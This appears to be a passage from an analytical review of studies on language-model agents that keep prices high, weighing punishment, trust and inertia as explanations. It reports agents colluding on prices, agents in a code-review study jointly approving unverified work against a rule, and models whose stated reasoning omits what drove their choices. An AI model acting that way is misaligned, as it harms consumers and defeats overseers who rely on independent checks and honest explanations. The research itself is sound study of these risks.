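for periods 101 to 300, with a separate constant *c* for each seller in each run. The coefficient *a* measures how closely an agent sticks to its own last price, and *b* how closely it follows its rival's.

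The rival coefficient *b* was 0.103 under the profit prompt and 0.022 under the undercutting prompt, though the second figure was significant only at the 10 per cent level. Agents with the profit prompt also stuck more closely to their own last price (0.484 against 0.280), which makes any reaction last longer. The agents that charged more thus wrote more about price wars and reacted more strongly to each other. Fish and colleagues conclude that the agents' behaviour is consistent with a scheme of reward and punishment, and that the scheme is steeper where prices are higher.

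But a reaction of 0.103 is small. By the logit formula, even a seller that only best-responds would cut its price by about 0.4 times as much as its rival did. It is also too small to deter anyone. Suppose both sellers charge 1.925 and one of them cuts to 1.66 for a single period, which earns it an extra 0.075. If the rival reacts as the equation predicts, it lowers its price by 0.103 × 0.265, or 0.027, in the next period, and by 0.484 times as much in each period after that. These reductions add up to

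$$0.265\times\frac{0.103}{1-0.484}\approx 0.053$$

Near the monopoly price, a seller loses about 0.005 in profit for every 0.01 that its rival's price falls. The rival's whole reaction therefore costs the deviator about 0.026, leaving it about 0.05 ahead. The deviator would still come out ahead if the loss per 0.01 were twice as large.

This doesn't rule out the threat of a price war. Most price changes late in a run are small adjustments, and GPT-4 might ignore those but start a price war after a large cut. If that threat worked, agents would avoid large cuts, so the price record wouldn't show a price war. Fish and colleagues could have tested this by forcing a large cut in a rival's price in their saved runs, but the tests they report change only an agent's notes.

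### DeepSeek agents that react more and charge less

Garra's replication with DeepSeek-V3.1 also had 21 runs for each prompt. The profit prompt again led to higher prices, but only about 5 per cent of its runs ended above the monopoly price. The average price under the undercutting prompt was below the Nash equilibrium price.

The notes also followed the earlier pattern. Garra's agents mentioned price wars in 1,610 sentences, nearly seven times as many as the GPT-4 agents did. Agents with the profit prompt wrote 73.5 per cent of the sentences about avoiding a price war. Agents with the undercutting prompt wrote 69.7 per cent of the sentences classed as about starting one, which often concerned aggressive responses or preparations. Garra couldn't afford the extra runs needed for planting, so these counts are only descriptive.

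The regression came out the other way round. In this table, the last column adds up an agent's reactions over all later periods to a one-period change in its rival's price, calculated as *b*/(1 − *a*):

| Agents | Own coefficient *a* | Rival coefficient *b* | Total reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, profit prompt | 0.484 | 0.103 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4, undercutting prompt | 0.280 | 0.022 | 0.03 |
| DeepSeek, profit prompt | 0.919 | 0.077 | 0.95 |
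| DeepSeek, undercutting prompt | 0.829 | 0.165 | 0.96 |

Among the DeepSeek agents, those that reacted more strongly in the next period charged less. This undermines the argument that a steeper punishment scheme supports a higher price. The argument fits the undercutting runs especially poorly, because agents in those runs followed each other's prices in the next period more closely than any of the others did, even though their average price was below Nash and there was no collusive price to protect.

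Neither ordering is very certain. If the estimates are treated as independent, the gap between the two rival coefficients for each model is only about 1.7 times its standard error, below the usual significance threshold of about 2. Garra found the same ordering in earlier parts of the runs, when prices were still moving and the reactions were stronger. But in a smaller sample of 14 runs, the profit prompt had the larger coefficient over periods 2 to 150.

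The contrast is also less stark in the total reactions, because DeepSeek agents with the profit prompt react less at first but for longer, and over time the two groups react about equally. By the arithmetic used for GPT-4, a total reaction of 0.95 would cost a seller that cut its price from 1.925 to 1.66 about 0.12, more than it gained, if it valued later profits as much as present ones. The DeepSeek agents' reactions might be strong enough to deter a price cut, but they are about equally strong under both prompts, so they can't explain why one prompt leads to high prices and the other to prices below Nash.

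Imitation would explain the coefficients just as well. Under each prompt, DeepSeek's two coefficients add up to almost exactly 1, so an agent's next price is close to a weighted average of its own last price and its rival's. With the profit prompt, the agent moves about 8 per cent of the way towards its rival's price each period. If one seller charges 1.80 and the other 1.60, they move to about 1.78 and 1.62 in the next period and eventually meet at 1.70. Their average never changes, so two imitators that start with high prices keep them high without having to fear or trust each other. Two prices that drift together for any common reason would produce similar coefficients.

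A positive coefficient also fits reciprocity, since a reciprocating agent follows its rival's price both up and down. The regression uses one coefficient for both directions, so it can't distinguish an agent that punishes price cuts from one that rewards price increases. A short-sighted best response to the rival's price also gives a positive coefficient.

### Lowering the price without removing the fear

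Garra also tried three ways of bringing prices down, with seven runs for each prompt and treatment. The first added a sentence to the prompt warning that an antitrust regulator was monitoring the market. The second subtracted expected damages from the profits of sellers whose prices stayed above the Nash price, without telling the agents why their profits had fallen. The third added a seller that charged a random price between about 1.43 and 1.52.

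| Treatment | Average price, profit prompt | Average price, undercutting prompt | Nash price | Price-war sentences per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.730 | 1.398 | 1.473 | 38 |
| Warning | 1.582 | 1.453 | 1.473 | 36 |
| Expected damages | 1.508 | 1.432 | 1.473 | 48 |
| Random entrant | 1.325 | 1.290 | 1.389 | 11 |

The warning lowered prices under the profit prompt, but they stayed above the Nash price in six of the seven runs. Expected damages brought the average close to the Nash price, and the random entrant pushed it below. The entrant also took customers from the other two sellers, so its effect includes ordinary competition as well as any disruption of their relationship. Garra describes the estimates as exploratory because there were so few runs.

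Garra reports that all three treatments reduced talk of price wars, because the total number of sentences about them fell from 1,610 to 503, 670 and 160. But the first total seems to come from 42 runs and each of the others from 14. The last column of the table therefore counts sentences per run. By that measure, only the random entrant clearly reduced such talk, and under expected damages the agents mentioned price wars more often than before.

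The expected-damages runs make it hard to infer the cause of high prices from the agents' notes or reactions. Prices were nearly competitive, yet agents with the profit prompt still wrote mostly about avoiding price wars. They also wrote about maintaining stable coordination at around $1.47, which is the Nash price. Their rival coefficient was 0.434, compared with 0.169 in the matching runs without damages, though both estimates are imprecise. Garra warns against assuming that a positive coefficient here reflects collusive punishment, since both sellers may have been adjusting to a lower price.

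The agents evidently responded to their profits, since they charged less once high prices earned them less. They didn't know about the damages, and Garra found no clear sign in their notes that they had guessed. An agent that fears retaliation would lower its prices in this situation, and so would one that learns by trial and error.

### Whether stated reasons are evidence of motive

If an agent writes that it is keeping its price up to avoid a price war, that may be its reason, or it may be a plausible statement that has little to do with the price it chooses. Some of GPT-4's plans clearly had no bearing on its price. When Fish and colleagues sorted the plans into 20 groups by meaning, one group was about reducing production costs, which the agents could not do.

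Experiments outside pricing also give reason to doubt that language models' explanations fully account for their behaviour. Miles Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that these explanations can leave out what influenced the models' answers. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues added hints to questions and found that when reasoning models used the hints, they often said so less than 20 per cent of the time. Planting avoids only part of this problem, because the agent's usual prices may depend on something it never writes down.

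Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, compared pricing agents' written reasoning with their behavior. Lee and Park ran nine models in the same kind of market, with two or three sellers, and asked each model to reason step by step before setting each price. For the two-seller runs, another language model listed the causes and effects each agent claimed, such as its rival's price affecting its own. They then checked the price record for the same links by testing whether past values of one quantity helped predict another.

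The most collusive model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, earned almost the full monopoly profit in the two-seller market. It priced cooperatively when it wrote about cooperating, and its stated intentions matched its pricing better than any other model's. Its claims about what influenced its prices matched them less well. In one run with three sellers, each agent referred to both of the others' prices, for six links in total, but the price record showed only one seller influencing one other. GPT-5, which also priced above Nash, showed all six links in both its reasoning and its prices. Across the nine models, Lee and Park found no significant relationship between how collusive a model was and how accurately it described its influences.

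Claude's missing links don't rule out fear of punishment, because the method can detect an influence only if prices move. If three sellers kept their prices steady because each expected the others to retaliate, the method would find no influence, and the reasoning could still be accurate. GPT-5's complete set of links doesn't prove punishment either, since sellers that copied each other's prices would produce the same links.

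The match between intentions and prices is even weaker evidence of motive. Lee and Park class a price as cooperative if it is clearly above the rival's last price and as competitive if it is clearly below, so two sellers that both hold the monopoly price count as neutral. They acknowledge that their categories can merge different motives. An agent that cooperates out of fear could get the same label as one that cooperates out of trust. With only six three-seller runs per model, small differences between models may also be noise.

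They conclude that regulators can't rely on reading agents' reasoning to detect collusion. They suggest testing whether the stated reasoning still holds when agents are presented with hypothetical price changes, which is close to a forced-deviation test. *Who Leads and Who Collects* treats agents' notes as descriptions, not as evidence of mechanism, and looks at actual undercutting. In its mixed markets, the model that set the highest prices cut its own price in response to only about one in five new undercuts. Its rivals had little to fear from undercutting it, and they usually charged a few cents less.

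Bichler and colleagues think language-model agents may pass up a profitable undercut because they expect it to lower the rival's future prices. However, they could reproduce the pricing of one group of their agents with a simple search rule that doesn't reason about the rival. The rule mostly repeats earlier choices, favours recently profitable prices and tries only a few higher ones. The agents in that group moved towards competitive prices, so the rule doesn't explain high prices. It does show that an agent can write about strategy while its prices follow a much simpler pattern.

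Human testimony has similar limits. Keppo and colleagues point out that nobody can verify whether executives who coordinate prices are reasoning strategically or following habits learned from experience.

### The language of cooperation

Fish and colleagues searched for the words "price war" and planted sentences containing them, so fear was the motive they were most likely to find. In Garra's notes, the group of sentences most typical of the profit prompt was about cooperative pricing, stability and mutual optimisation, and it was almost nine times as common under that prompt as under the other. On a simple reading, this suggests implicit trust more than fear.

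Cooperative language isn't clear evidence of implicit trust either. One agent in the expected-damages runs called "continued cooperation the most reliable strategy for profit maximization". It may have expected its rival not to undercut it, but the reason it gave for not undercutting its rival was its own profit. Implicit trust also requires a willingness to keep prices high when undercutting would be more profitable, and a phrase like "cooperative pricing" doesn't establish that. An agent might use the phrase whenever both prices are high, even if it is afraid to cut its own.

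No known study has planted statements of trust in a pricing agent's notes. Planting a sentence such as "keep cooperating with the competitor" would probably raise prices, since GPT-4 tended to follow its planted notes, but that would be no better evidence for trust than the existing result is for fear. A factual note that the rival never reacts to price cuts would be a better test, since it should lead an agent that fears a price war to cut its price, but not an agent that trusts its rival.

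## What happens when the rival, the patience or the memory changes

Experimenters can change a language-model agent's circumstances as well as its notes. If the agent keeps its price high because it fears retaliation, it should cut the price once it has no future profits to lose or its rival can no longer see what it charges. If it keeps the price high because it trusts its rival, replacing the rival should have more effect. If it is only repeating what it did before, none of these changes should have much effect until it loses its record of the past. Three 2026 studies vary these conditions, but only one does so after the agents have settled into cooperation.

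### Patience as a line in the prompt

Keppo and colleagues placed pairs of agents in the standard two-seller market, using a small open model derived from DeepSeek-R1. The prompt gave each agent a discount factor, 0.95 for patient agents and 0 for impatient ones, and asked it to maximise discounted profit. Each pair played until the two prices had stayed within 5 per cent of each other for 100 consecutive periods, up to a limit of 1,000 periods. There were ten runs of each pairing, and five more with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini.

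The last column of this table shows the profit, calculated with the logit formula, that each GPT-5-mini seller would earn if both charged the average price. The Nash profit is 0.223 and the monopoly profit is 0.337.

| Pair | DeepSeek price | GPT-5-mini price | GPT-5-mini profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 2.31 | 0.24 |
| One patient, one impatient | 1.62 | 2.00 | 0.33 |
| Two impatient agents | 1.47 | 1.05 | 0.02 |
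| Two patient agents, one without the rival's prices | 1.58 | 2.09 | 0.32 |

The DeepSeek prices match the punishment explanation's prediction. Retaliation can't deter an agent that places no value on the future, and two such agents charged almost exactly the Nash price of 1.473. Guilt about exploiting a rival doesn't depend on patience, so a trusting pair might have kept its prices high. But the prompt also told the impatient agents that only this period's profit mattered, which could have overridden a trusting disposition too.

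The agents may also have read "impatient" as an instruction to undercut. The DeepSeek agents stopped at the Nash price, where further cuts lose money, so they weren't simply undercutting. The GPT-5-mini agents went below it to 1.05, where each earned about a tenth of the Nash profit. Either could have more than tripled its profit in that same period by raising its price to about 1.33, as an agent that cared only about the present would have done. The patient GPT-5-mini pair charged well above the monopoly price and earned little more than at the Nash price. For this model, the discount factor seems to have worked partly as a cue to price high or low.

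A market with one seller would help separate the two effects. Without a rival there is nobody to retaliate, and the most profitable price is the same at any discount factor. If an impatient monopolist still charged less than a patient one, the instruction would be affecting the price directly. Keppo and colleagues ran a single-seller check, in which the DeepSeek agent found roughly the right price, but its prompt set the discount factor at 0.95.

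The behaviour of the mixed GPT-5-mini pair is hard to explain by fear of punishment. The two prices averaged 2.00 and were within 5 per cent of each other, so the impatient seller charged at least about 1.95. Its best response was about 1.69, which would have raised its profit for the period by nearly a third. It had no reason to worry about the next period, yet it stayed close to its rival's price. The same model with the same instruction priced almost at cost against another impatient agent, so its price depended heavily on its partner's. That fits reciprocity, but it also fits an agent that copies its rival's price and has never tested a large cut.

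In the mixed DeepSeek pair, the patient seller's price can be explained without punishment threats or implicit trust. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, it charged about 1.65 and its impatient rival about 1.60. If the rival always plays its best response, the patient seller earns the most by charging 1.64. The rival then charges about 1.55, and the patient seller earns 0.237, compared with 0.223 at the Nash price. A far-sighted seller would therefore charge roughly what this one did, because its rival responds to a higher price by raising its own. Ordinary price leadership would thus produce nearly the same numbers, although Keppo and colleagues interpret the lower average price as weakened tacit collusion.

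### A rival that cannot see

In the next experiment, both agents were patient but only one could see its rival's past prices. This should weaken any threat of punishment. In Keppo and colleagues' model, the other seller's required patience rises as the chance of detection falls. If the rival notices a deviation with probability ρ, restraint pays when

$$\delta\ge\frac{\pi^d-\pi^c}{\pi^d-\pi^c+\rho\,(\pi^c-\pi^*)}$$

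where $\pi^d$ is the profit from deviating for one period, $\pi^c$ the profit from holding the shared price and $\pi^*$ the Nash profit. In the standard market at the monopoly price, the threshold is about 0.40 when the rival notices every cut, 0.57 when it notices half of them and 0.87 when it notices one in ten. With no chance of detection, no amount of patience is enough.

The DeepSeek agents behaved much as this predicts. In the run described in detail, the seller without data settled at 1.60 and stayed there. The other seller first tried a higher price, saw that its rival didn't follow, and then tested a cut. It wrote that the rival's steady price let it capture more of the market "by slightly undercutting their price". It ended at 1.55, close to its best response of 1.53. A seller that wanted to return its rival's restraint would have stayed at 1.60, so this run is evidence against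 the trust explanation as well as for fear of punishment.

The seller without data could have noticed the cut, since its own sales would have fallen by about 9 per cent, but it left its price alone. Early on, it wrote that it was keeping its price unchanged out of caution. It could not see its rival's restraint, which might have given it grounds for trust, and it never found out whether a lower price would be more profitable.

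When one GPT-5-mini agent could no longer see its rival's prices, the average price fell from 2.31 to 2.09, which Keppo and colleagues count as weaker collusion. But 2.31 was above the price that maximizes the sellers' joint profit, so the fall would have raised their profits. The mixed-patience pair came even closer to the monopoly profit. If these agents depended on a threat that both had to be able to carry out, removing one agent's view of the other's prices should have lowered their profits.

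### The larger model that ends up cheaper

Differences in model size hardly affected the price. When Keppo and colleagues paired the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with a 14-billion-parameter version, prices averaged 1.78, compared with 1.80 for two of the larger model. The mixed pair took longer to settle, 458 periods compared with 195. Keppo and colleagues describe the larger model as a leader that anchors the price and the smaller one as a follower.

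In the run they describe, the larger model did hold a steadier price. Over the first 344 periods it changed its price 48 times, compared with 83 for the smaller model, and mentioned avoiding price wars 97 times. But once the smaller model had settled between 1.80 and 1.85, the supposed leader moved to 1.75 and stayed just below it. The smaller model tolerated this, even though at prices of 1.75 and 1.80 it earns 0.300 and the larger model earns 0.343. Both would earn 0.327 if they charged 1.80.

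The larger model took only part of the available gain. Its best response to 1.80 would have been about 1.61, for a profit of 0.364. It wrote that a price just below its rival's would win customers while avoiding a price war. A seller might choose such a price if it expected its rival to ignore a small cut and punish a large one. No one forced a large cut to test that expectation, so it may have been wrong.

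Pairing the language model with a Q-learner brought prices down further. After 1,000 periods, the lower of the two prices averaged 1.51 against a frozen Q-learner and 1.58 against one that was still learning. Keppo and colleagues think the Q-learner couldn't interpret the language model's attempts to cooperate. A trained Q-learner also tends to price near the Nash level against an unfamiliar Q-learner, so the failure may have little to do with language models. The language model lowered its price to match when the Q-learner undercut it, so the prospect of a price war didn't keep its price high once cuts had begun.

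### Adding sellers

Keppo and colleagues also ran markets with three, four and five patient DeepSeek agents. They report prices 36, 11 and 3 per cent above the competitive level, but they measure all three from the two-seller Nash price of 1.47. The Nash price falls as sellers join the market, so these percentages understate how far prices stayed above the Nash price in each market. The table below shows benchmarks recalculated from the logit formula. The last column is the lowest discount factor at which grim trigger would sustain the monopoly price.

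| Sellers | Price | Nash price | Monopoly price | Collusion index | Patience needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.93 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 0.26 | 0.62 |

Groups of three sellers charged the monopoly price, perhaps partly because it is a round number. Groups of five charged at least 15 per cent above the Nash price for five sellers. The true figure is higher, because this one is based on 1.51, the average of the lowest price in each run. Keppo and colleagues say that collusion failed to emerge among five sellers, but their evidence is that the prices failed a convergence test, which requires every pair of prices to be within 5 per cent of each other. That test is harder to pass with five sellers because there are ten pairs to compare, instead of the one pair there is with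 two sellers.

Restraint did weaken with four and five sellers, even though the agents were patient enough for a threat to sustain the monopoly price in all four markets. The prompt gave every agent a discount factor of 0.95, and five sellers need only 0.62. The extra sellers must therefore have caused some other difficulty, such as settling on a common price or predicting how four rivals would react. The weaker restraint is usually counted in favour of the punishment explanation, since more sellers need more patience, but similar difficulties might well weaken trust too.

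Tolety (2025), in *Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion*, found a similar pattern in repeated Dutch auctions, in which language models that couldn't communicate decided when to accept payouts posted by a platform. Prices were systematically above the competitive level with few bidders and returned to it as bidders were added. Tolety also derived a threshold for when collusion can last and reported that the simulations agreed with it.

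A simple case shows why such a threshold rises with the number of bidders. Suppose *n* bidders cooperate and each wins an equal share of auctions, so that each earns 1/*n* per auction on average. A bidder that accepts early wins a profit of almost 1 now but nothing once the others compete. Cooperating then pays if

$$\frac{1/n}{1-\delta}\ge 1\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \delta\ge 1-\frac{1}{n}$$

Two bidders need a discount factor of 0.5, five need 0.8 and twenty need 0.95. The requirement rises much faster than in the logit market because one bidder can take everything.

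Some of Tolety's models coordinated on an obvious moment to accept, while others waited in line with the theoretical incentives. The second pattern is better evidence that the incentives mattered, because an obvious moment can explain how bidders acted together but not why none of them moved earlier.

### Four models in one market

*Who Leads and Who Collects* varies the models behind the agents rather than the number of agents. Its market has four sellers, a Nash price of 1.331 and a monopoly price of 2.054. The agents run on the cheapest models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek, with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. Some markets used one model for all four sellers, some used two models with two sellers each, and the rest used all four models. Each combination had 20 runs of 200 periods. The prompt told the agents to seek long-run profit and didn't mention undercutting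 or identify the rivals.

When all four sellers ran the same model, the profit-based collusion index averaged 0.79 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini, 0.24 for DeepSeek and −0.15 for GPT. GPT's index was negative because prices in most of its markets drifted far above the monopoly level and the sellers lost customers, not because they competed. The four Claude sellers kept prices close to the monopoly level, so the weaker restraint among Keppo and colleagues' four sellers doesn't hold for language models in general.

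These differences seem to come largely from each model's opening price and when it stops changing its price. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. Prices then fell for up to 30 periods and mostly held steady after that. In four of the 20 Gemini markets, however, the sellers settled at their opening price of 3.00, where each earned 0.034 per period. They described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium that no seller had an incentive to leave.

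That description was badly wrong. Any one of the four sellers could have earned about 0.54, sixteen times its actual profit, by cutting its price to 1.79. The threat of a return to the Nash price couldn't have deterred that cut, since Nash profits of 0.08 were more than double what the sellers were earning. Trust doesn't explain the high prices either, because lower prices would have helped all four. The sellers apparently hadn't learned that a price cut would raise their profits, and they described this mistake as cooperation.

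Mentions of price wars were no better a guide to profits. They appeared in DeepSeek sellers' notes in 53 per cent of periods and in Claude sellers' notes in only 4 per cent, yet markets with only Claude sellers were far more profitable. These counts include the mixed markets, so they partly reflect which rivals each model faced. Still, if fear of a price war kept prices high, one would expect such mentions to be most common in the notes of the most successful model.

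### Tolerating the undercutter

In the mixed markets, sellers that charged a little less than their rivals earned more, and the difference lasted. When two Gemini sellers faced two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. DeepSeek earned about a fifth more than Gemini, a gap of about 0.033 per period, or 0.28 of the difference between the Nash and monopoly profits. Gemini still earned nearly twice the Nash profit.

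How the sellers reacted to a new undercut changed during the run:

| Model | Cut its price next period, periods 2–30 | Cut its price next period, periods 31–200 | Periods with any price change, 31–200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 51% | 22% | 8% |
| Claude | 54% | 18% | 3% |
| GPT | 23% | 30% | 23% |
| DeepSeek | 63% | 31% | 27% |

Early on, the two models that did most to keep prices high responded to about half of the undercuts they faced. Later they responded to only about one in five. A threat carried out so rarely is weak, especially since the paper counts any price cut, however small, as a response.

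Retaliation was not too expensive either. At the average prices in the Gemini–DeepSeek market, one Gemini seller that matched DeepSeek's 1.79 would have raised its profit by about 12 per cent for as long as the other sellers kept their prices unchanged. A seller maximising only its current-period profit would therefore have cut its price. Gemini may have held back because matching risked another cut from DeepSeek, which cut again more readily than any other model early in the runs. In that case, the threat of punishment would still explain Gemini's high price, but no comparable threat would be restraining DeepSeek.

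DeepSeek also showed some restraint. With the others at their average prices, its best response was about 1.51, or thirty-four cents below Gemini, which would have raised its profit by almost a third. It stopped six cents below Gemini. Many undercuts were even smaller. The paper counts a seller as having matched an undercut if it ends within two cents of the rival. Late in the run, Gemini met this test 48 per cent of the time but cut its price only 22 per cent of the time, so in at least a quarter of cases the rival had undercut by only a cent or two or had moved back up by itself. A seller that ignores a one-cent cut may still respond to a thirty-cent one, and the experiment didn't force a cut that large.

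Gemini kept holding back after its rival stopped, so its tolerance wasn't the kind of trust that answers restraint with restraint. It wasn't unconditional generosity either, because Gemini and Claude responded to undercutting about half the time in the first 30 periods. The small firm in the Cournot experiment profited from its rivals' restraint in much the same way, but those rivals couldn't see which firm was responsible, whereas the rivals here could.

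Inertia fits better, since a third of the Gemini sellers and two fifths of the Claude sellers never changed their prices again after period 30. But inertia doesn't explain everything, because sellers were much more likely than usual to cut their prices after a new undercut. Claude sellers changed their prices, in either direction, in only 3 per cent of late periods, but cut them after 18 per cent of undercuts. Some of this difference may arise because undercuts happened mostly in markets where prices were still changing.

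The market with two Gemini and two Claude sellers was the most profitable of all, although mixed markets should have been less cooperative if trust rested on similarity. Its index of 0.92 was higher than either model achieved with its own copies. The market with all four models averaged only 0.02, but it included a GPT seller, and GPT kept most markets from settling. Excluding markets with GPT, 50 of 60 two-model runs settled on stable prices, compared with 52 of 60 single-model runs. The agents could sustain high prices without knowing which models their rivals were, so these results don't show how they would treat a known copy.

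### Cooperation that outlasts its reward

In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) took pairs of agents that were already cooperating and changed one thing at a time. The setting is code review rather than a market. Each agent checks a piece of code, then decides whether to approve the other's work. An agent may approve only if it has seen the complete log of that work, but messages are too short to carry the log, so every approval breaks the rules. Agents receive points when their verdicts are correct, and because the work usually is correct, approving it usually earns points. Cahyono calls it collusion when both agents approve.

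The experiment used 15 saved pairs from each of three models and continued them for about five rounds under different conditions. The figures below are the shares of rounds in which both agents approved.

| Condition | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward stops, agents not told | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Reward stops, one agent replaced | 0% | 0% | 0% |
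| Reward continues, one agent replaced | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Reward continues, both replaced | 12% | 79% | 16% |
| Reward stops, both memories wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that had never received a reward never colluded, so the reward was needed to start the collusion. Once collusion had started, the reward mattered much less. Two of the models kept colluding almost without exception after reading that the reward had stopped. Retaliation can't explain this, because a partner's refusal no longer led to any loss.

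The zeros after a replacement come entirely from the newcomers, which never approved unverified work without a reward, so they are not good evidence of trust between particular partners. The remaining GPT-6-Luna agent kept approving in 73 per cent of its verdicts. In a separate test, Cahyono told this agent that its partner was new and had no memory of earlier rounds. The rate stayed at 73 per cent, and none of the agent's stated reasons mentioned the replacement. An agent that cooperated because it trusted its old partner should have hesitated when told that the partner was new.

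Reciprocity is harder to rule out. The messages reviewing both agents' verdicts stopped when the reward did, so the remaining agent may not have known that the newcomer was rejecting its work. It might have kept cooperating because it believed its partner was cooperating too. A test in which the remaining agent could see the rejections would be more informative.

Other results suggest that the agents had not learned loyalty to their partner, although they were willing to bend one impossible rule. When an auditor asked GPT-6-Luna agents whether they had received the full log, the partner lost ten points if they answered honestly. All 60 answers from colluding agents were honest. When their partner had described work as possibly wrong, they approved it in only 2 of 27 cases.

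Once the messages could carry what the rule required, colluding agents rejected deliberately faulty work as reliably as new agents did, so they were not merely repeating the word "accept". Their habit was more like a settled view that a summary is good enough, which they picked up again from their own records. Removing the past conversations ended GPT-6-Luna's collusion, left it at 45 per cent for Gemini and had no effect on DeepSeek, which could apparently reconstruct the practice from what remained.

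The contents of the record mattered as well as its length. In a small test with five GPT-6-Luna pairs, Cahyono stopped the reward and limited each agent's memory to its last five rounds. Both agents approved in 24 per cent of the first five rounds and never in the next five, by which time the rewarded rounds had dropped out of memory. Pairs that kept their full history stayed at 72 per cent throughout. So for this model, continued approval depended on remembering rounds in which it had been rewarded.

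The collusion did not always persist. When the tasks involved searching a database instead of checking code, telling GPT-6-Luna agents that the reward had stopped nearly ended the collusion, with only 1 joint approval in 25 rounds. Cahyono also selected pairs that had begun colluding quickly, and these may be more persistent than other pairs.

A more basic difference from a market is that an agent gives up nothing by approving, whereas a seller that keeps its price high gives up profit it could have made in that same period. While the reward lasts, each agent gains from its own correct approvals whatever its partner does. The results show that language-model agents can continue a practice after the reason for it has gone, but not that they would keep passing up a gain to do so.

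Cahyono tried the same design in the standard pricing market with GPT-6-Luna. Three of five pairs settled in a band around the monopoly price. Prices stayed in the band in all 30 of the following periods when both sellers were kept, in 9 of 30 when one was replaced, and in 1 of 30 when both were. New sellers opened near the price ceiling, so the replacements pushed prices above the monopoly level rather than down toward competition. A useful version of the test would need agents that price competitively when they start afresh.

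### Incentive, partner or history

Keppo and colleagues' DeepSeek agents charged less when they had no reason to value the future, while most of Cahyono's agents kept showing restraint after their reward had gone. Both results could hold for the same agent, because the studies changed the incentive at different times. Keppo and colleagues set the discount factor before the first period, so they measured how incentives affect the behaviour that agents settle into. Cahyono's study removed the incentive after its agents had settled into their behaviour.

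*Who Leads and Who Collects* fits this order of events, since its sellers reacted to rivals while prices were falling and much less afterwards. The partner also seems to matter most at the beginning. Gemini's high opening price raised prices in the markets it joined, and an impatient GPT-5-mini agent ended with prices near cost or near 2.00, depending on its partner's patience. In Cahyono's experiment, a new partner changed what the pair did together but hardly changed the remaining GPT-6-Luna agent.

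If this is right, an agent might learn to hold back because of incentives and then continue because its record shows it holding back. Similarly, Tran and Yu's first pair of pricing agents kept their prices high after training, although neither would punish a cut. Unlike those agents, a language model carries much of its history in text, which an experimenter can remove.

None of these studies changed the sellers' patience once a market had settled. The closest was a small test by Cahyono in an auction market with five buyers and five sellers, which removed a chief executive's pressure for higher margins partway through. Prices didn't move under any condition, even when the sellers' memories were wiped, so the test can't show what was keeping prices steady. A better test would take a saved pair of patient sellers after 200 periods and set one seller's discount factor to 0, at first leaving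 its market record and notes in place. If that seller cut its price at once, concern about the future had been keeping the price up. If it cut its price only after losing its record, its own history had been keeping the price up. If it kept its price high even without the record, but only while its rival did the same, reciprocity would remain a possible explanation.
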